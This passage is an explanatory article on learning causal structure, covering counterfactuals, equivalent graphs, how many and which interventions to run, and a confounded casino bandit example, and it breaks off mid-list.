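# Learning causal structure by choosing interventions and counterfactual questions

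## Causal models and the three kinds of question

Causal learning means finding out what affects what, such as whether a drug helps patients or which genes a given gene controls. A learner can observe a system or intervene to change something in it, and much of the research concerns how much can be learned in each way. The mathematics goes back to the American biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes later contributions from computer science, econometrics, epidemiology and philosophy. The version most researchers use today owes much of its form to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its basic object is the structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable's value from its direct causes and from unobserved background factors, together with a probability distribution over those factors.

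### Bananas and migraines

One of the encyclopedia's examples concerns a woman named Cheryl, who grabs whatever food is at hand on her way to work. Now and then she has a potassium deficiency that she cannot feel. It makes her likely to eat a banana, and it also makes her likely to get a migraine. Write K, B and M for the deficiency, the banana and the migraine, each equal to 1 on days when it occurs and 0 otherwise. These equations reproduce the encyclopedia's probabilities:

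- K = U₁
- B = K xor U₂
- M = K xor U₃

"Xor" means "one or the other but not both", so B equals K except on days when U₂ is 1, when it has the opposite value. The U's are background factors, which represent everything outside the model that affects what happens that day. U₁ is 1 on 20% of days, U₂ and U₃ are each 1 on 10% of days, and the three are independent.

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. Here it is B ← K → M. The graph records only which variables enter which equation, so it holds less information than the equations do. Missing arrows matter as much as the ones drawn, because leaving out an arrow from B to M amounts to claiming that bananas do not affect migraines.

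Suppose Cheryl keeps a diary. She will find a migraine on about 65% of the days when she eats a banana and on about 12% of the others, and she may well swear off bananas. An intervention would show her the mistake. To intervene is to set a variable from outside, written do(X = x), so that its usual causes no longer decide its value. In the model this means striking out the equation for B, writing B = 1 in its place and leaving the other two lines alone. Nothing in those lines depends on B, so migraines come on 26% of days under do(B = 1), and on 26% of days under do(B = 0) too. (A soft intervention changes a mechanism without cutting it off. Regular cash payments to parolees raise their income, but savings and jobs go on affecting it as well.)

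K is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them vary together even if neither affects the other. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, use the same working definition and acknowledge that it simplifies the strict one, which refers to the smallest sets of variables that an analyst must adjust for. Cheryl can easily adjust for K if she can get her potassium measured. Her migraine rate is 90% on deficient days and 10% on other days, with or without a banana. Weighting these rates by the share of each kind of day gives 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, the migraine rate she would find by running the experiment, provided that she has the right graph and data on the confounder.

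Without that data, a longer diary doesn't help. In an example from *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025), students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades, and aptitude may explain both. A million more records of the same sort cannot settle whether a struggling student should study less. That takes outside knowledge of which explanations are plausible, or a different kind of data.

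### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three kinds, which he pictures as rungs on a ladder. The first kind is about what a learner sees, such as how likely Y is given that X has a particular value. The second is about what happens if somebody acts. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's example of the difference, a person who sees that the lights are on infers that someone is home, but a person who switches them on does not. The third kind, counterfactual questions, is about what would have happened in the same case had something been different, such as whether my headache would have gone away without the aspirin I took.

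Counterfactual questions can look like questions about action in the past tense, but they use evidence differently. If a doctor gives a patient a drug and she fails to recover, the probability that she recovered, given all that, is trivially zero. Take instead a patient who did not recover, where nobody knows whether she had the drug, and ask whether she would have recovered with it. Her failure to recover is now evidence about her. It makes it likelier that she went without the drug, and likelier that she has a weak immune system, and both belong in the answer. With a full structural causal model in hand, the calculation takes three steps:

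1. Infer the background factors from what happened, by updating their probabilities on the evidence.
2. Change the variable, by replacing its equation with the value in question.
3. Recompute the outcome from the changed equations and the updated background factors.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an invented population in which the three kinds of question get very different answers. A quarter of the people are naturally resistant to a disease. A drug saves every resistant patient who takes it and kills every non-resistant patient who takes it. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of non-resistant patients survive. Doctors cannot observe resistance but can observe high blood pressure, which occurs in 95% of resistant people and in no one else. They prescribe the drug to 90% of patients with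 high blood pressure and 10% of those without it.

In the records, 74% of patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. But if a health official gave the drug to everybody, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if the official withheld it from everybody. Resistance is the confounder because it leads both to survival and, through the symptom, to the prescription.

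Suppose we ask whether the drug would have saved a patient who went without it and died. Step one updates the probability that he is resistant. In the whole population it is 25%, but most resistant patients show the symptom, get the drug and live, so only about 2% of the untreated patients who died are resistant. Step two sets the drug variable to 1. In step three, resistant patients live and the others die, so the probability that the drug would have saved him is about 2%. For an untreated patient who lived, the same procedure gives about an 11% chance of surviving with the drug, so nearly nine in ten such patients would have died had they taken it. The doctors in this model therefore prescribe fairly well, although three quarters of patients would die if everyone took the drug. Nobody could have learned this from the survival rates alone, either in the records or in the official's experiment.

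### What experiments leave open

Those three steps need the full equations, which a learner rarely has. More often it has the results of experiments. Two small models show how little those results can determine.

Let U be a fair coin, tossed once for each patient and hidden from everybody. X is 1 if the patient gets a treatment, and Y is 1 if the patient recovers. In model A, Y = U. In model B, Y = X xor U.

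| Patient's U | Model A, untreated | Model A, treated | Model B, untreated | Model B, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Y = 0 | Y = 0 | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
| 1 | Y = 1 | Y = 1 | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |

Every column holds one recovery and one failure, so P(Y = 1 | do(X)) is 0.5 in both models, for either value of X. A randomised trial of any size would therefore give the same result in both. But the treatment changes nobody's outcome in model A, while in model B it cures half the patients and harms the other half. A patient who had the treatment and failed to recover would also have failed to recover without it in model A, but would certainly have recovered without it in model B. Bareinboim and colleagues use a nearly identical pair, adapted from one of Pearl's, and point out that blame for a patient's death depends on which model is true.

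Gilligan-Lee, Yīng and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals*, explain the trouble by counting. When cause and effect are both yes-or-no variables, there are only four ways for an individual to respond: Y is always 0, Y is always 1, Y copies X, or Y is the opposite of X. The unknowns are the four types' shares of the population. They must add up to 1, which leaves three free numbers, and experiments supply two equations:

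- P(Y = 0 | do(X = 0)) = share of "copy" + share of "always 0"
- P(Y = 0 | do(X = 1)) = share of "opposite" + share of "always 0"

The experimental rates leave one number undetermined. Model A is an even mixture of "always 0" and "always 1", model B is an even mixture of "copy" and "opposite", and many models lie between them. If both rates are one half, the share of "always 0" can be any number t from 0 to 0.5. The probability that an untreated patient with Y = 0 would still have had Y = 0 under treatment is 2t, so it can be anything from 0 to 1.

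Data can often narrow down the answer to a counterfactual question without settling it. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 11% of people exposed to asbestos develop lung cancer, as do 6% of those not exposed, and there is no confounding. Ted was exposed and has the disease, and we want to know the probability that he would have avoided it without exposure. If 6% of people get the cancer regardless and another 5% get it only if exposed, the probability is 5/11, or about 45%. If instead 11% get it only if exposed and a different 6% get it only if not exposed, the probability is 100%. The second possibility seems medically odd, but the two rates don't rule it out. If Ted sues his employer, an American civil court will ask whether it is more probable than not that he would have stayed healthy without exposure, and the data allow either answer.

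The counterfactual information missing from interventional data grows with the size of the system. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) builds a family of models on n yes-or-no variables that all predict the same outcome for every hard intervention (one that replaces a mechanism with a constant), on any combination of variables. The models still give 2^(n/2) different sets of counterfactual answers. More hard interventions cannot tell these models apart, though some special experimental arrangements do measure particular counterfactuals.

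### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such cases are typical. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost any structural causal model, knowing the answers to all the questions on one layer is not enough to answer every question on the layer above.

Here, "almost any" means that the models in which a higher layer collapses into a lower one have measure zero, much as a single point on a line has zero length. If we draw a model at random from a smooth distribution over all models with the same observed variables, the probability of drawing one of these exceptions is zero.

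Exceptions exist even though they have zero probability. Let X be a coin flip and let Y copy X. Experiments will show Y matching X every time, which rules out every response type except "copy" and so settles all the counterfactuals. People build switches and logic circuits to behave this way, with one part following another without fail, but a smooth probability distribution over all possible models gives such devices zero probability. The step from seeing to doing has no exceptions, because every model has a rival that matches it on all passive data and differs on some intervention. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also gives this result.

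The theorem concerns a learner who has data from a lower layer and makes no assumptions. It does not mean that such data can never help answer a higher-layer question, and the paper that proves it warns against reading it that way. Cheryl got from seeing to doing once she had a graph and a potassium reading. The theorem establishes that she needed something of that kind.

### Graphs that fit the same data

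The graph itself has to come from somewhere, and passive data seldom pin it down. Two causal graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences among the variables, so that these independences cannot tell the graphs apart in passive data. The standard illustration is a trio:

- A → B → C
- A ← B → C
- A ← B ← C

In the chain A → B → C, the fork A ← B → C and the reversed chain A ← B ← C, A and C vary together, but the association disappears once B is known. In *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, Verma and Pearl (1990) use Bayes' law to show that the three structures are equivalent. The chain needs the probabilities P(a), P(b | a) and P(c | b), while the fork needs P(b), P(a | b) and P(c | b). Since P(a)P(b | a) = P(a, b) = P(b)P(a | b), either set can be calculated from the other. The same argument applies to the reversed chain.

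In the graph A → B ← C, by contrast, A and C are independent until B is known, and then they become related. Researchers call B a collider because two arrows meet there. Under Verma and Pearl's general test, two graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders, counting only those whose two causes have no link between them.

Equivalent graphs can imply very different effects for the same intervention. Let A be a fair coin, let B match A 90% of the time, and let C match B 90% of the time. If the arrows run from A to C, setting A to 1 makes C equal to 1 with probability 0.82. If they run from C to A, the probability stays at 0.5. The passive data are the same in both cases, so an intervention, for instance on B, is needed to tell the three equivalent graphs apart. Passive data are sometimes enough. For example, when the equations are linear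 and the background noise does not follow a bell curve, finer features of the data reveal the direction of the arrows. Hidden common causes make the problem harder because they add further graphs that fit the data.

### Selection bias

Colliders also explain how a learner can find a relationship that isn't there. Selection bias is the distortion that arises when the variables under study affect which cases are observed. *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* gives the example of a university that admits students who are good at academic work, good at sport, or both. Suppose that half of all applicants are good at each and that the two talents are independent. Four kinds of applicant are then equally common, and the university rejects the kind with neither talent. Half of the academically strong students it admits are good at sport, but all of the academically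 weak ones are, because they would not have been admitted otherwise. Someone who studied only the admitted students could wrongly conclude that academic and athletic ability work against each other.

Admission is the collider here, and looking only at admitted students conditions on it. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, bias can result from failing to condition on a confounder or from conditioning on a collider. Hospital records can show the same collider bias, because two risk factors that are unrelated in the population can appear negatively associated among patients.

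### How a query set fails

A learner's query set is all the observations, interventions and counterfactual questions it uses. The set can fail by leaving several models consistent with the results, as when a trial of any size cannot distinguish model A from model B. This is the mildest failure, because a careful learner can know that it has not yet identified a single model.

A query set can also favour a wrong model. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, describe a clinic where doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients, who never recover on either treatment, and treatment 1 to everyone else. If treatment 1 lowers the recovery rate by ten percentage points relative to treatment 0, the recovery rates in the records could be 0% on treatment 0 and 37.5% on treatment 1, while random assignment would give 40% and 30%. A learner that uses the records without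 knowing that age affects both the prescription and the outcome will pick the worse treatment, and will become more confident in that choice with each patient.

A model may also be right in only one context, meaning the conditions held fixed while the learner asked its questions. The Stanford encyclopedia models a gas grill with an equation that makes the flame equal to the gas level multiplied by the igniter (1 if pressed, 0 if not), leaving out oxygen. A learner could turn the knob and press the igniter many times and find the equation correct every time, because oxygen was always present. The result is a selective model, which gives correct answers to the questions the learner asked but wrong answers, or none, to others. Lange and Kording think that agents with limited time and attention should aim for "good enough" models of this sort, and the grill equation is good enough for a cook.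 But such a model may fail when someone uses it in a different context. Bashir and colleagues give the example of an effect of smoking on gum disease, estimated in a specialist dental clinic. The estimate holds for the general population only after adjusting for differences in how severe people's disease is and how they look after their health.

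## Experiments on a graph: how many are needed and which to run next

Suppose a learner has used passive data to narrow the possibilities to the three equivalent graphs of the previous section: the chain A → B → C, the fork A ← B → C and the reversed chain A ← B ← C. It has no reason to prefer any of them, so it gives each a probability of 1/3. It can now intervene on one variable and must choose which.

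Setting B from outside changes only the variables downstream of B, which are C in the chain, A in the reversed chain and both in the fork. The learner can therefore identify the right graph from this one experiment. Setting A is less useful. If B and C change, the chain is right, but if they don't, the learner needs another experiment to tell the fork from the reversed chain.

Expected information gain puts numbers on the difference. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about the hypotheses, in bits, that a test would bring. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is zero when one hypothesis is certain and highest when all are equally likely. For an intervention a with possible results x, and G standing for the unknown graph,

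EIG(a) = H(G) − Σₓ P(x | a) · H(G | x, a)

Three equally likely graphs have an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. Intervening on B always reduces that to zero, so it gains the full 1.585 bits. Intervening on A reduces it to zero one time in three and otherwise leaves two equally likely graphs, which have an entropy of 1 bit. The average remaining entropy is therefore 0.667 bits, and the gain is 0.918 bits. Intervening on C gains the same amount as intervening on A, by symmetry.

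These figures assume enough samples to show with certainty which variables responded. A single case gives much less information. Suppose neighbouring variables match 90% of the time, as in the earlier example, and the learner sets B to 1 in one case. If A is then 0 and C is 1, the probability of the chain rises from 33% to 76%. But the most common result is that A and C are both 1, which raises the probability of the fork only to 47%. On average, one case with B set to 1 gives 0.27 bits, compared with 0.13 bits for one with A set to 1. B is therefore still the better target, but the learner will need many cases.

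### How many experiments are enough

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) work out how many experiments a learner needs for N variables in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, first presented in 2005. If each experiment randomises at most one variable, N − 1 experiments are always enough and, in the worst case, necessary. If an experiment may randomise any number of variables at once, each independently, the number is log₂(N) + 1, with the logarithm rounded down. For eight variables, the two numbers are seven and four, and for a hundred they are 99 and seven.

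The proof goes pair by pair. What an experiment reveals about two variables, V and W, depends on which of them it randomises:

- **One of them, say V.** If W goes on varying with V whichever other variables the learner adjusts for, there is an arrow V → W. If it doesn't, either the arrow runs from W to V or the two have no direct link. Eberhardt and colleagues call this a directional test.
- **Neither.** The data show whether the two have a direct link but, in the worst case, not which way it runs. This is an adjacency test.
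- **Both.** The learner finds out nothing about the pair, because randomising a variable cuts off every arrow into it.

Each pair therefore needs either a directional test and an adjacency test, or a directional test in each direction. One way to cover every pair among eight variables is to number the variables from 0 to 7 in binary and, in each experiment, randomise those with a 1 in a particular digit.

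| Experiment | Variables it randomises |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 4 | none |

Any two of the numbers differ in at least one digit, so three experiments test every pair in at least one direction. All three experiments randomise variable 7, so the learner sees what 7 affects but cannot tell a variable that affects 7 from one that has no link with it. The fourth experiment, passive observation, lets the learner tell them apart. With only seven variables, the learner can leave the number 7 unused, and three experiments are enough.

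Laboratories can often set only a few variables at a time. If they can set at most k of the N variables, and k is less than N/2, then (N/k − 1) + (N/2k) log₂ k experiments suffice. Sixteen variables set four at a time need at most seven experiments, compared with 15 when set one at a time and five with no limit.

The learner needs the most experiments when every variable is linked to every other and, by bad luck, each variable it randomises is an effect of all those it hasn't yet tried. Most graphs need fewer. Choosing experiments by chance also helps. *Subset verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* (Choo and Shiragur, 2023) cites a 2014 proof that a learner that can randomise large groups of variables, and picks the groups by chance, needs on average only on the order of log(log N) experiments.

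All of these results rest on strong assumptions. There must be no hidden common causes, selection bias or feedback, and no two effects may cancel out and hide a link. Each experiment must also supply enough data to determine the independences exactly.

### What an incomplete set of targets leaves open

Few learners get to run the whole series of experiments. The graphs that fit both a learner's passive data and the data from the experiments it did run form an interventional equivalence class. According to Ni (2026) in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, Hauser and Bühlmann worked out in 2012 what these classes look like. The basic rule is that an intervention on a set of variables reveals the direction of every link between a variable in the set and one outside it. Other directions may then follow by deduction.

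The trio shows both points. Suppose the learner sets A and B responds. Then A → B is certain. So is B → C, even though the experiment didn't test that link directly, because an arrow from C to B would have made B a collider, which the passive data would have shown. Now suppose B does not respond. Then the arrow is B → A, but the link between B and C may still run either way, and the two remaining graphs differ on whether setting B would change C. Repeating the experiment on A will not settle this. Which arrows remain unknown therefore depends on the true graph as well as on the targets, so a learner can't know in advance how much a short series of experiments will reveal.

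A learner can know roughly how well its experiments will work on average. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) studies the share of true arrows that learners fail to orient when they intervene on single variables picked at random. In dense random graphs, the expected share is roughly inversely proportional to the number of variables. In sparse graphs, the share doesn't shrink to zero, but it varies less from graph to graph as the graphs grow. Large systems may therefore be less difficult than the worst-case bounds suggest.

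### Choosing the next experiment

Instead of fixing the series beforehand, a learner can pick each experiment in the light of the last. Murphy, and independently Tong and Koller, asked in 2001 which single intervention would be the most informative given a probability for every graph. Toth, Lorch and colleagues, in *Active Bayesian Causal Inference* (2022), turned the idea into a general procedure:

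1. Start with a probability distribution over whole causal models, meaning the graph, the equations and the amount of noise.
2. For each candidate intervention (a variable and a value to set it to), simulate results from models drawn from that distribution, and compute the expected information gain.
3. Run the candidate with the highest score on the real system and collect a small batch of data.
4. Update the distribution by Bayes' rule, which multiplies each model's probability by how well it predicted the data, and go back to step 2.

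The calculation takes a lot of computing because the number of possible graphs grows quickly with the number of variables. There are 25 possible graphs without feedback on three variables and 29,281 on five, so for more than five variables the learner works with a sample of graphs and approximates the rest.

Toth and colleagues tried this on simulated systems of 20 variables, starting from 50 passive samples and adding five with each experiment. Learners that chose experiments for the information they expected to gain recovered the graph better than learners that only observed or picked targets at random. Their advantage was less clear at predicting the effects of interventions, where the version designed to learn the full model did only marginally better than one that picked both targets and values at random.

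*Learning Neural Causal Models with Active Interventions* (Scherrer, Bilaniuk and colleagues, 2021) uses a score that takes less computation. Its learner is a neural network that stores a probability for each possible arrow. The learner draws a set of graphs from those probabilities, simulates every candidate intervention on every graph, and divides the variance between the graphs' average results by the variance within each graph. A high ratio means the graphs disagree about an intervention's result by more than random scatter would explain, so the learner chooses the intervention with the highest ratio.

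On dense random graphs of 15 variables, this learner ended with no errors, while the same network with random intervention targets ended with an average of 7.2 arrows to add, remove or reverse. This was partly because it soon stopped intervening on variables that affect nothing. It also recovered from early mistakes, whereas the random learner could settle on a wrong estimate that was very hard to correct. On real measurements of proteins in cells, both versions finished six links away from the consensus graph, though the active one needed less data to get there. Researchers have doubts about that consensus graph, so it is unclear how many of the six are mistakes.

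Neither procedure has a rule for when to stop. In *FOCUS*, Xu and Zhang (2026) start with no data and add one sample at a time. After each sample, the learner fits its best model and looks for the rival that is hardest to distinguish from it. A rival is any model with a different graph or a noticeably different strength for some arrow. The learner then shifts towards interventions that distinguish the two, but it still tries any option it has used fewer than √t times by round t. It stops once the evidence against every rival passes a threshold. Xu and Zhang prove that the graph and all the strengths will then be right with the probability the user chose. They also prove that nothing is lost by setting each variable only to its lowest or highest permitted value.

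Simulations with five to seven variables, run 1,000 times for each setting, compared FOCUS with random choice, Scherrer and colleagues' score and a Bayesian method. In the six-variable setting reported in most detail, FOCUS started a little more slowly than the others and then overtook them. The graph was often correct well before the estimated strengths of its arrows had settled, so a learner that stops as soon as it has the arrows may still be badly wrong about the size of a treatment's effect.

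*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) trains a small language model to choose interventions. At each step the model proposes four interventions, and the program tries each on a copy of the learner, then runs the best one. The best and worst of the four become a training example for the language model. ACE trains on these comparisons because the gain from an experiment falls about 500-fold as the learner improves, while the ranking of the candidates stays fairly stable.

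On a system with five variables, the median prediction error was 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a Bayesian design. With 30 variables, the mean error was 1.95, compared with about 5.8 for random choice and two other simple rules. These results come from only three to five runs per method. The graph was given in advance, so the learner only had to estimate the equations. Each trial on a copy also used data from the true system, which is easy to generate in a simulator but would require a separate experiment in a laboratory.

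### When the greedy choice is slow

Toth and colleagues' learner is greedy, meaning that it chooses the experiment expected to give the most information immediately. *Sample Efficient Active Learning of Causal Trees* (Greenewald, Katz and colleagues, 2019) shows how badly this strategy can perform.

They consider tree-shaped graphs with no loops and no colliders. One variable is the root and all the arrows run away from it, so finding the graph amounts to finding the root. (In the trio, the root is A in the chain, B in the fork and C in the reversed chain.) With enough samples, intervening on a variable shows whether it is the root. If it isn't, one of its neighbours won't change, and the root lies on that neighbour's side.

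In a small branching tree with K hubs at its tips and very many leaves attached to each hub, the root is almost certainly a leaf if every variable is equally likely to be the root. A sensible learner intervenes at the centre, sees which branch the root is on, moves one step that way and repeats. It finds the root in at most log₂(K) + 1 interventions, with the logarithm rounded up.

The greedy learner tests the hubs first. Any given hub has only a 1-in-K chance of being the right one, but intervening on the right one identifies the exact leaf at once, which yields a huge number of bits. Intervening at the centre, where only three branches meet, can yield little more than 1.6 bits. With enough leaves, the average gain from a hub is higher, so the learner tries one hub after another and needs at least K/2 interventions on average. For 64 hubs that is 32 or more, against at most seven for the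 sensible plan. The large gain is not a reason to test hubs first, because the learner will get those bits whenever it reaches the right hub. A test at the centre gets it there sooner, but the greedy score doesn't include that benefit.

This construction proves that the greedy rule has no general guarantee, but it is a poor guide to how the rule does in practice because it gives each hub about e^(4K) leaves. For 64 hubs, that is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Greenewald and colleagues obtain a guarantee for trees with a simple change: they intervene on a central variable, one that leaves no branch with more than half of the remaining probability. On a tree of n variables, this never takes more than log₂(n) interventions, rounded up, and on average it takes at most twice as many as the best possible plan. In the trio, the central variable is B, so both rules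 choose B.

For systems with feedback, *Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* (2025) uses another score, the expected number of graphs that will remain. In the trio, this number is 1 after an intervention on B and 5/3 after an intervention on A or C, so B is again the best choice.

### Learning one effect and ignoring the rest

So far the aim has been to learn the whole graph, but often that isn't necessary. Suppose the learner with the three graphs only wants to know whether B affects C, which it does in the chain and the fork but not in the reversed chain. The same formula applies, with the answer to that question in place of the graph.

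| Intervene on | Gain about the whole graph (bits) | Gain about whether B affects C (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.918 | 0.252 |
| B | 1.585 | 0.918 |
| C | 0.918 | 0.918 |

C is now as good a target as B. If B responds when the learner sets C, the arrow runs from C to B; if not, it runs from B to C. Two times in three, however, the learner will finish without knowing whether A affects B or B affects A, so its model is deliberately selective. This is worthwhile if setting C takes far fewer resources than setting B.

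*Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning* (Zhang, Dong and Huan, 2025) gives a six-variable example in which the question is what happens to X₅ and X₆ when X₃ is set to 10. A design meant to learn the full model intervenes on X₁ and X₂, while one meant to answer the question intervenes on X₃ and X₂. The method also plans the whole series of experiments together, which addresses the problem with choosing experiments greedily. It did better than existing methods in simulations, especially when the experimental budget was small. Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage to how little of the model the answer determines. If the answer determined the entire model, the two aims would coincide, and the less it determines, the more effort a full-model design wastes.

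Toth and colleagues found a similar result in earlier experiments on five-variable systems. The goal was to estimate the effect of X₃ on X₅, and the learner that chose its experiments for that purpose beat all the others. When it could not intervene on X₃ and had to use other variables instead, it still beat them from about the tenth experiment on. The learner that aimed at the full model came second when it could intervene on every variable, so it is a reasonable default for anyone who doesn't yet know what they will want to ask.

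A learner that needs the directions of only some links may still need many interventions. Choo and Shiragur construct graphs in which one intervention would orient all the target links if the learner knew which one to make. Without that knowledge, any method may need, in the worst case, as many interventions as there are variables in the smallest set that touches every target link. When the goal is to orient the whole graph, not knowing the best interventions in advance matters much less. It multiplies the number needed by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of variables.

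Targeting one effect makes most sense when experiments are expensive and it is already clear which decision depends on them. A company developing a drug may need to know how one molecule influences a disease, but not how the rest of the cell works. If it later wants to act on a different molecule, however, the old experiments may be of little use, and it may have to spend some of the savings on new ones. A full causal model would already have included the second molecule's effect.

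### Wrong priors and hidden causes

As Toth and colleagues note, a learner that updates by Bayes' rule can converge on the true model only if it gave that model some probability at the start. The rule updates a model's probability by multiplying it, so a probability of zero stays zero.

Ruling out the true graph can make a learner nearly certain of a wrong one. Suppose the fork is the true graph, but the learner has ruled it out and considers the two chains equally likely. It sets B to 1 in 1,000 cases, again with 90% matching. Cases in which A and C agree fit both chains equally well. A and C differ in about 180 cases, and each of those multiplies the odds by nine in favour of one chain or the other. In the long run these cases favour each chain equally often, but chance will typically put one chain ahead by about ten cases. The learner then holds odds of more than three billion to one in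 favour of a wrong graph.

It could catch the error by checking the winner's predictions. Each chain implies that one of A and C will match B only half of the time, but in the data both match it 90% of the time. Another fix is to use no prior over graphs. Xu and Zhang's FOCUS does this by considering every graph without feedback and repeatedly returning to interventions it has seldom tried. However, it assumes linear equations with bell-curve noise and known limits on effect strengths, and it doesn't allow for hidden common causes.

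Hidden confounders invalidate the pair-by-pair argument. Suppose an unobserved variable affects both V and W, which have no effect on each other. V and W vary together in passive data, so the adjacency test finds a link. The learner then randomises V, and W doesn't respond. Using the rules above, the learner wrongly concludes that the arrow runs from W to V. Randomising W as well would have exposed the mistake, since V would not have responded either. An adjacency test followed by a single randomisation is therefore reliable only if there are no hidden common causes.

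A confounder is harder to detect when V does affect W. An experimenter can detect it by comparing W when V is merely observed to take a value with W when V is set to that value. In the previous section's invented drug population, patients who took the drug survived far more often than people would if everyone took it. Without a common cause or feedback, the two rates would be equal, so the difference reveals the confounder.

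Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph*, build on this comparison to give a full procedure for systems that may contain both feedback and hidden causes. Their method first identifies which variables lie downstream of which, and so where the feedback loops are, and then identifies the individual arrows. It then uses independence tests to find hidden causes of variables that have no direct link, and the comparison of seeing with doing to find hidden causes of variables that do. Allowing for both complications can require more experiments, and larger ones, than allowing for feedback alone.

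They miss hidden causes shared by two variables that affect each other. Ni's equations for a feedback loop, X = aY + noise and Y = bX + noise, suggest why. When an experiment sets X, Y changes by b for each unit change in X. In passive data, however, the noise in Y also affects X through the loop, so the observed relationship differs from b even if no hidden cause affects both. A difference between passive and experimental data therefore no longer reveals a confounder.

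A learner can also aim to recover only an order of causes and effects, without finding hidden confounders. For this, the analysis of large random graphs mentioned above requires only that an intervention noticeably shift every variable downstream of its target and no others. Hidden confounders don't interfere with that, because setting a variable from outside removes their influence on it.

When the causal graph is known, including its hidden causes, and the aim is to estimate a single effect, researchers can choose experiments by how much they narrow the range of possible values for that effect. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (Maringgele and Etesami, 2026) scores each experiment by how much it is guaranteed to narrow that range, whatever the result. Many candidate experiments guarantee no narrowing, and simple checks on the graph alone eliminated an average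 of 74% of candidates in random graphs and 63% in standard benchmark networks.

Maringgele and Etesami's worked example uses a US health survey of 5,833 people to estimate how much physical activity raises the chance of being free of diabetes. Because there may be hidden causes such as genetic predisposition, the survey data show only that the effect lies between −0.445 and 0.419, a range 0.864 wide. Making a random group active would narrow the range by at least 0.50, and making one inactive would narrow it by at least 0.36. Each of these experiments is assigned a cost of 2. Learning what share of people would get diabetes only if they were active is assigned a cost of 1 and would narrow the range by at least 0.44. This share is a counterfactual quantity, and in practice its value would probably come from a medical argument that it is zero.

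With a budget of 3, the best choice is the counterfactual share together with the inactive group, which guarantees a reduction of 0.78. The active group is the better experiment on its own, but adding the counterfactual share to it leaves the guarantee at 0.50. An analyst who chose the best single experiment first and then used the rest of the budget would therefore end up with the weaker pair.

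## The greedy casino: a question that randomisation does not ask

An experimenter who sets a variable usually ignores the value it would have had if she had left it alone, but that value can be worth recording. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes an invented casino where neither watching the gamblers nor running a randomised trial shows which slot machine to play. But a gambler can triple his chance of winning by taking note of which machine he first chose.

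In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payout rates and tries to win as often as possible. This casino has two machines. The owners have found that a gambler's choice between them depends on whether he is drunk and whether the lights are blinking, although the gamblers don't realise this. Half of the gamblers are drunk, the lights blink half of the time, and the two are independent. The owners fit sensors that detect drunkenness, and set the chances of winning as follows:

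| Situation | Machine the gambler wants | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, no blinking | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, blinking | 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk, no blinking | 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk, blinking | 1 | 20% | 40% |

The four situations are equally common, and in each of them the gambler wants the machine that pays less.

Suppose a visitor watches people play. Those who choose machine 1 are either sober when the lights aren't blinking or drunk when they are, and on average they win 15% of the time. Those who choose machine 2 also win 15% of the time. The law requires a rate of at least 30%, so state inspectors recruit gamblers from the floor and assign each one to a machine at random. Each machine now gets gamblers from all four situations, so the win rate on machine 1 is (10 + 50 + 40 + 20)/4 = 30%, and the rate on machine 2 is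 the same. The casino passes the inspection even though its ordinary customers win at half the legal minimum rate.

The two sets of results differ, which reveals a confounder. But within each set the machines pay out at the same rate, and more data of either kind would only confirm this.

### Taking the first choice into account

The useful question is how likely a gambler who was about to play machine x would be to win if he played machine a. This counterfactual quantity is written E[Y_a | X = x], where X is the machine he would naturally choose and Y_a is his result if he plays a (1 for a win, 0 for a loss).

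Gamblers about to play machine 1 come from the first and last rows of the table. They win 15% of the time if they go ahead, but (50 + 40)/2 = 45% of the time if they switch to machine 2. Gamblers about to play machine 2 come from the middle rows, which give the same two figures. Every gambler should therefore switch machines. Even a player who could see the whole table would do no better. A gambler can follow this rule without knowing that drink and lights affect the odds.

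With only two machines, the 45% also follows from the data that the visitor and the inspectors already have. The randomised rate for machine 2 is an average over the half of gamblers who wanted it and the half who didn't:

0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × E[Y₂ | X = 1]

The unknown term must be 0.45. With more than two machines, this calculation doesn't show which one a gambler should switch to. *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners* (Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim, 2017) describes a casino with four machines, where gamblers win 20% of the time on the machine they choose and 40% of the time on a random one. By the same arithmetic, each machine pays out about 47% of the time on average to people who wanted a different one. But for each gambler, one of the other three machines pays out 60% of the time, one 50% and one 30%.

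Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl's solution is to randomise separately within each group of gamblers who want the same machine:

1. Stop the gambler just before he plays, and record which machine he was about to choose.
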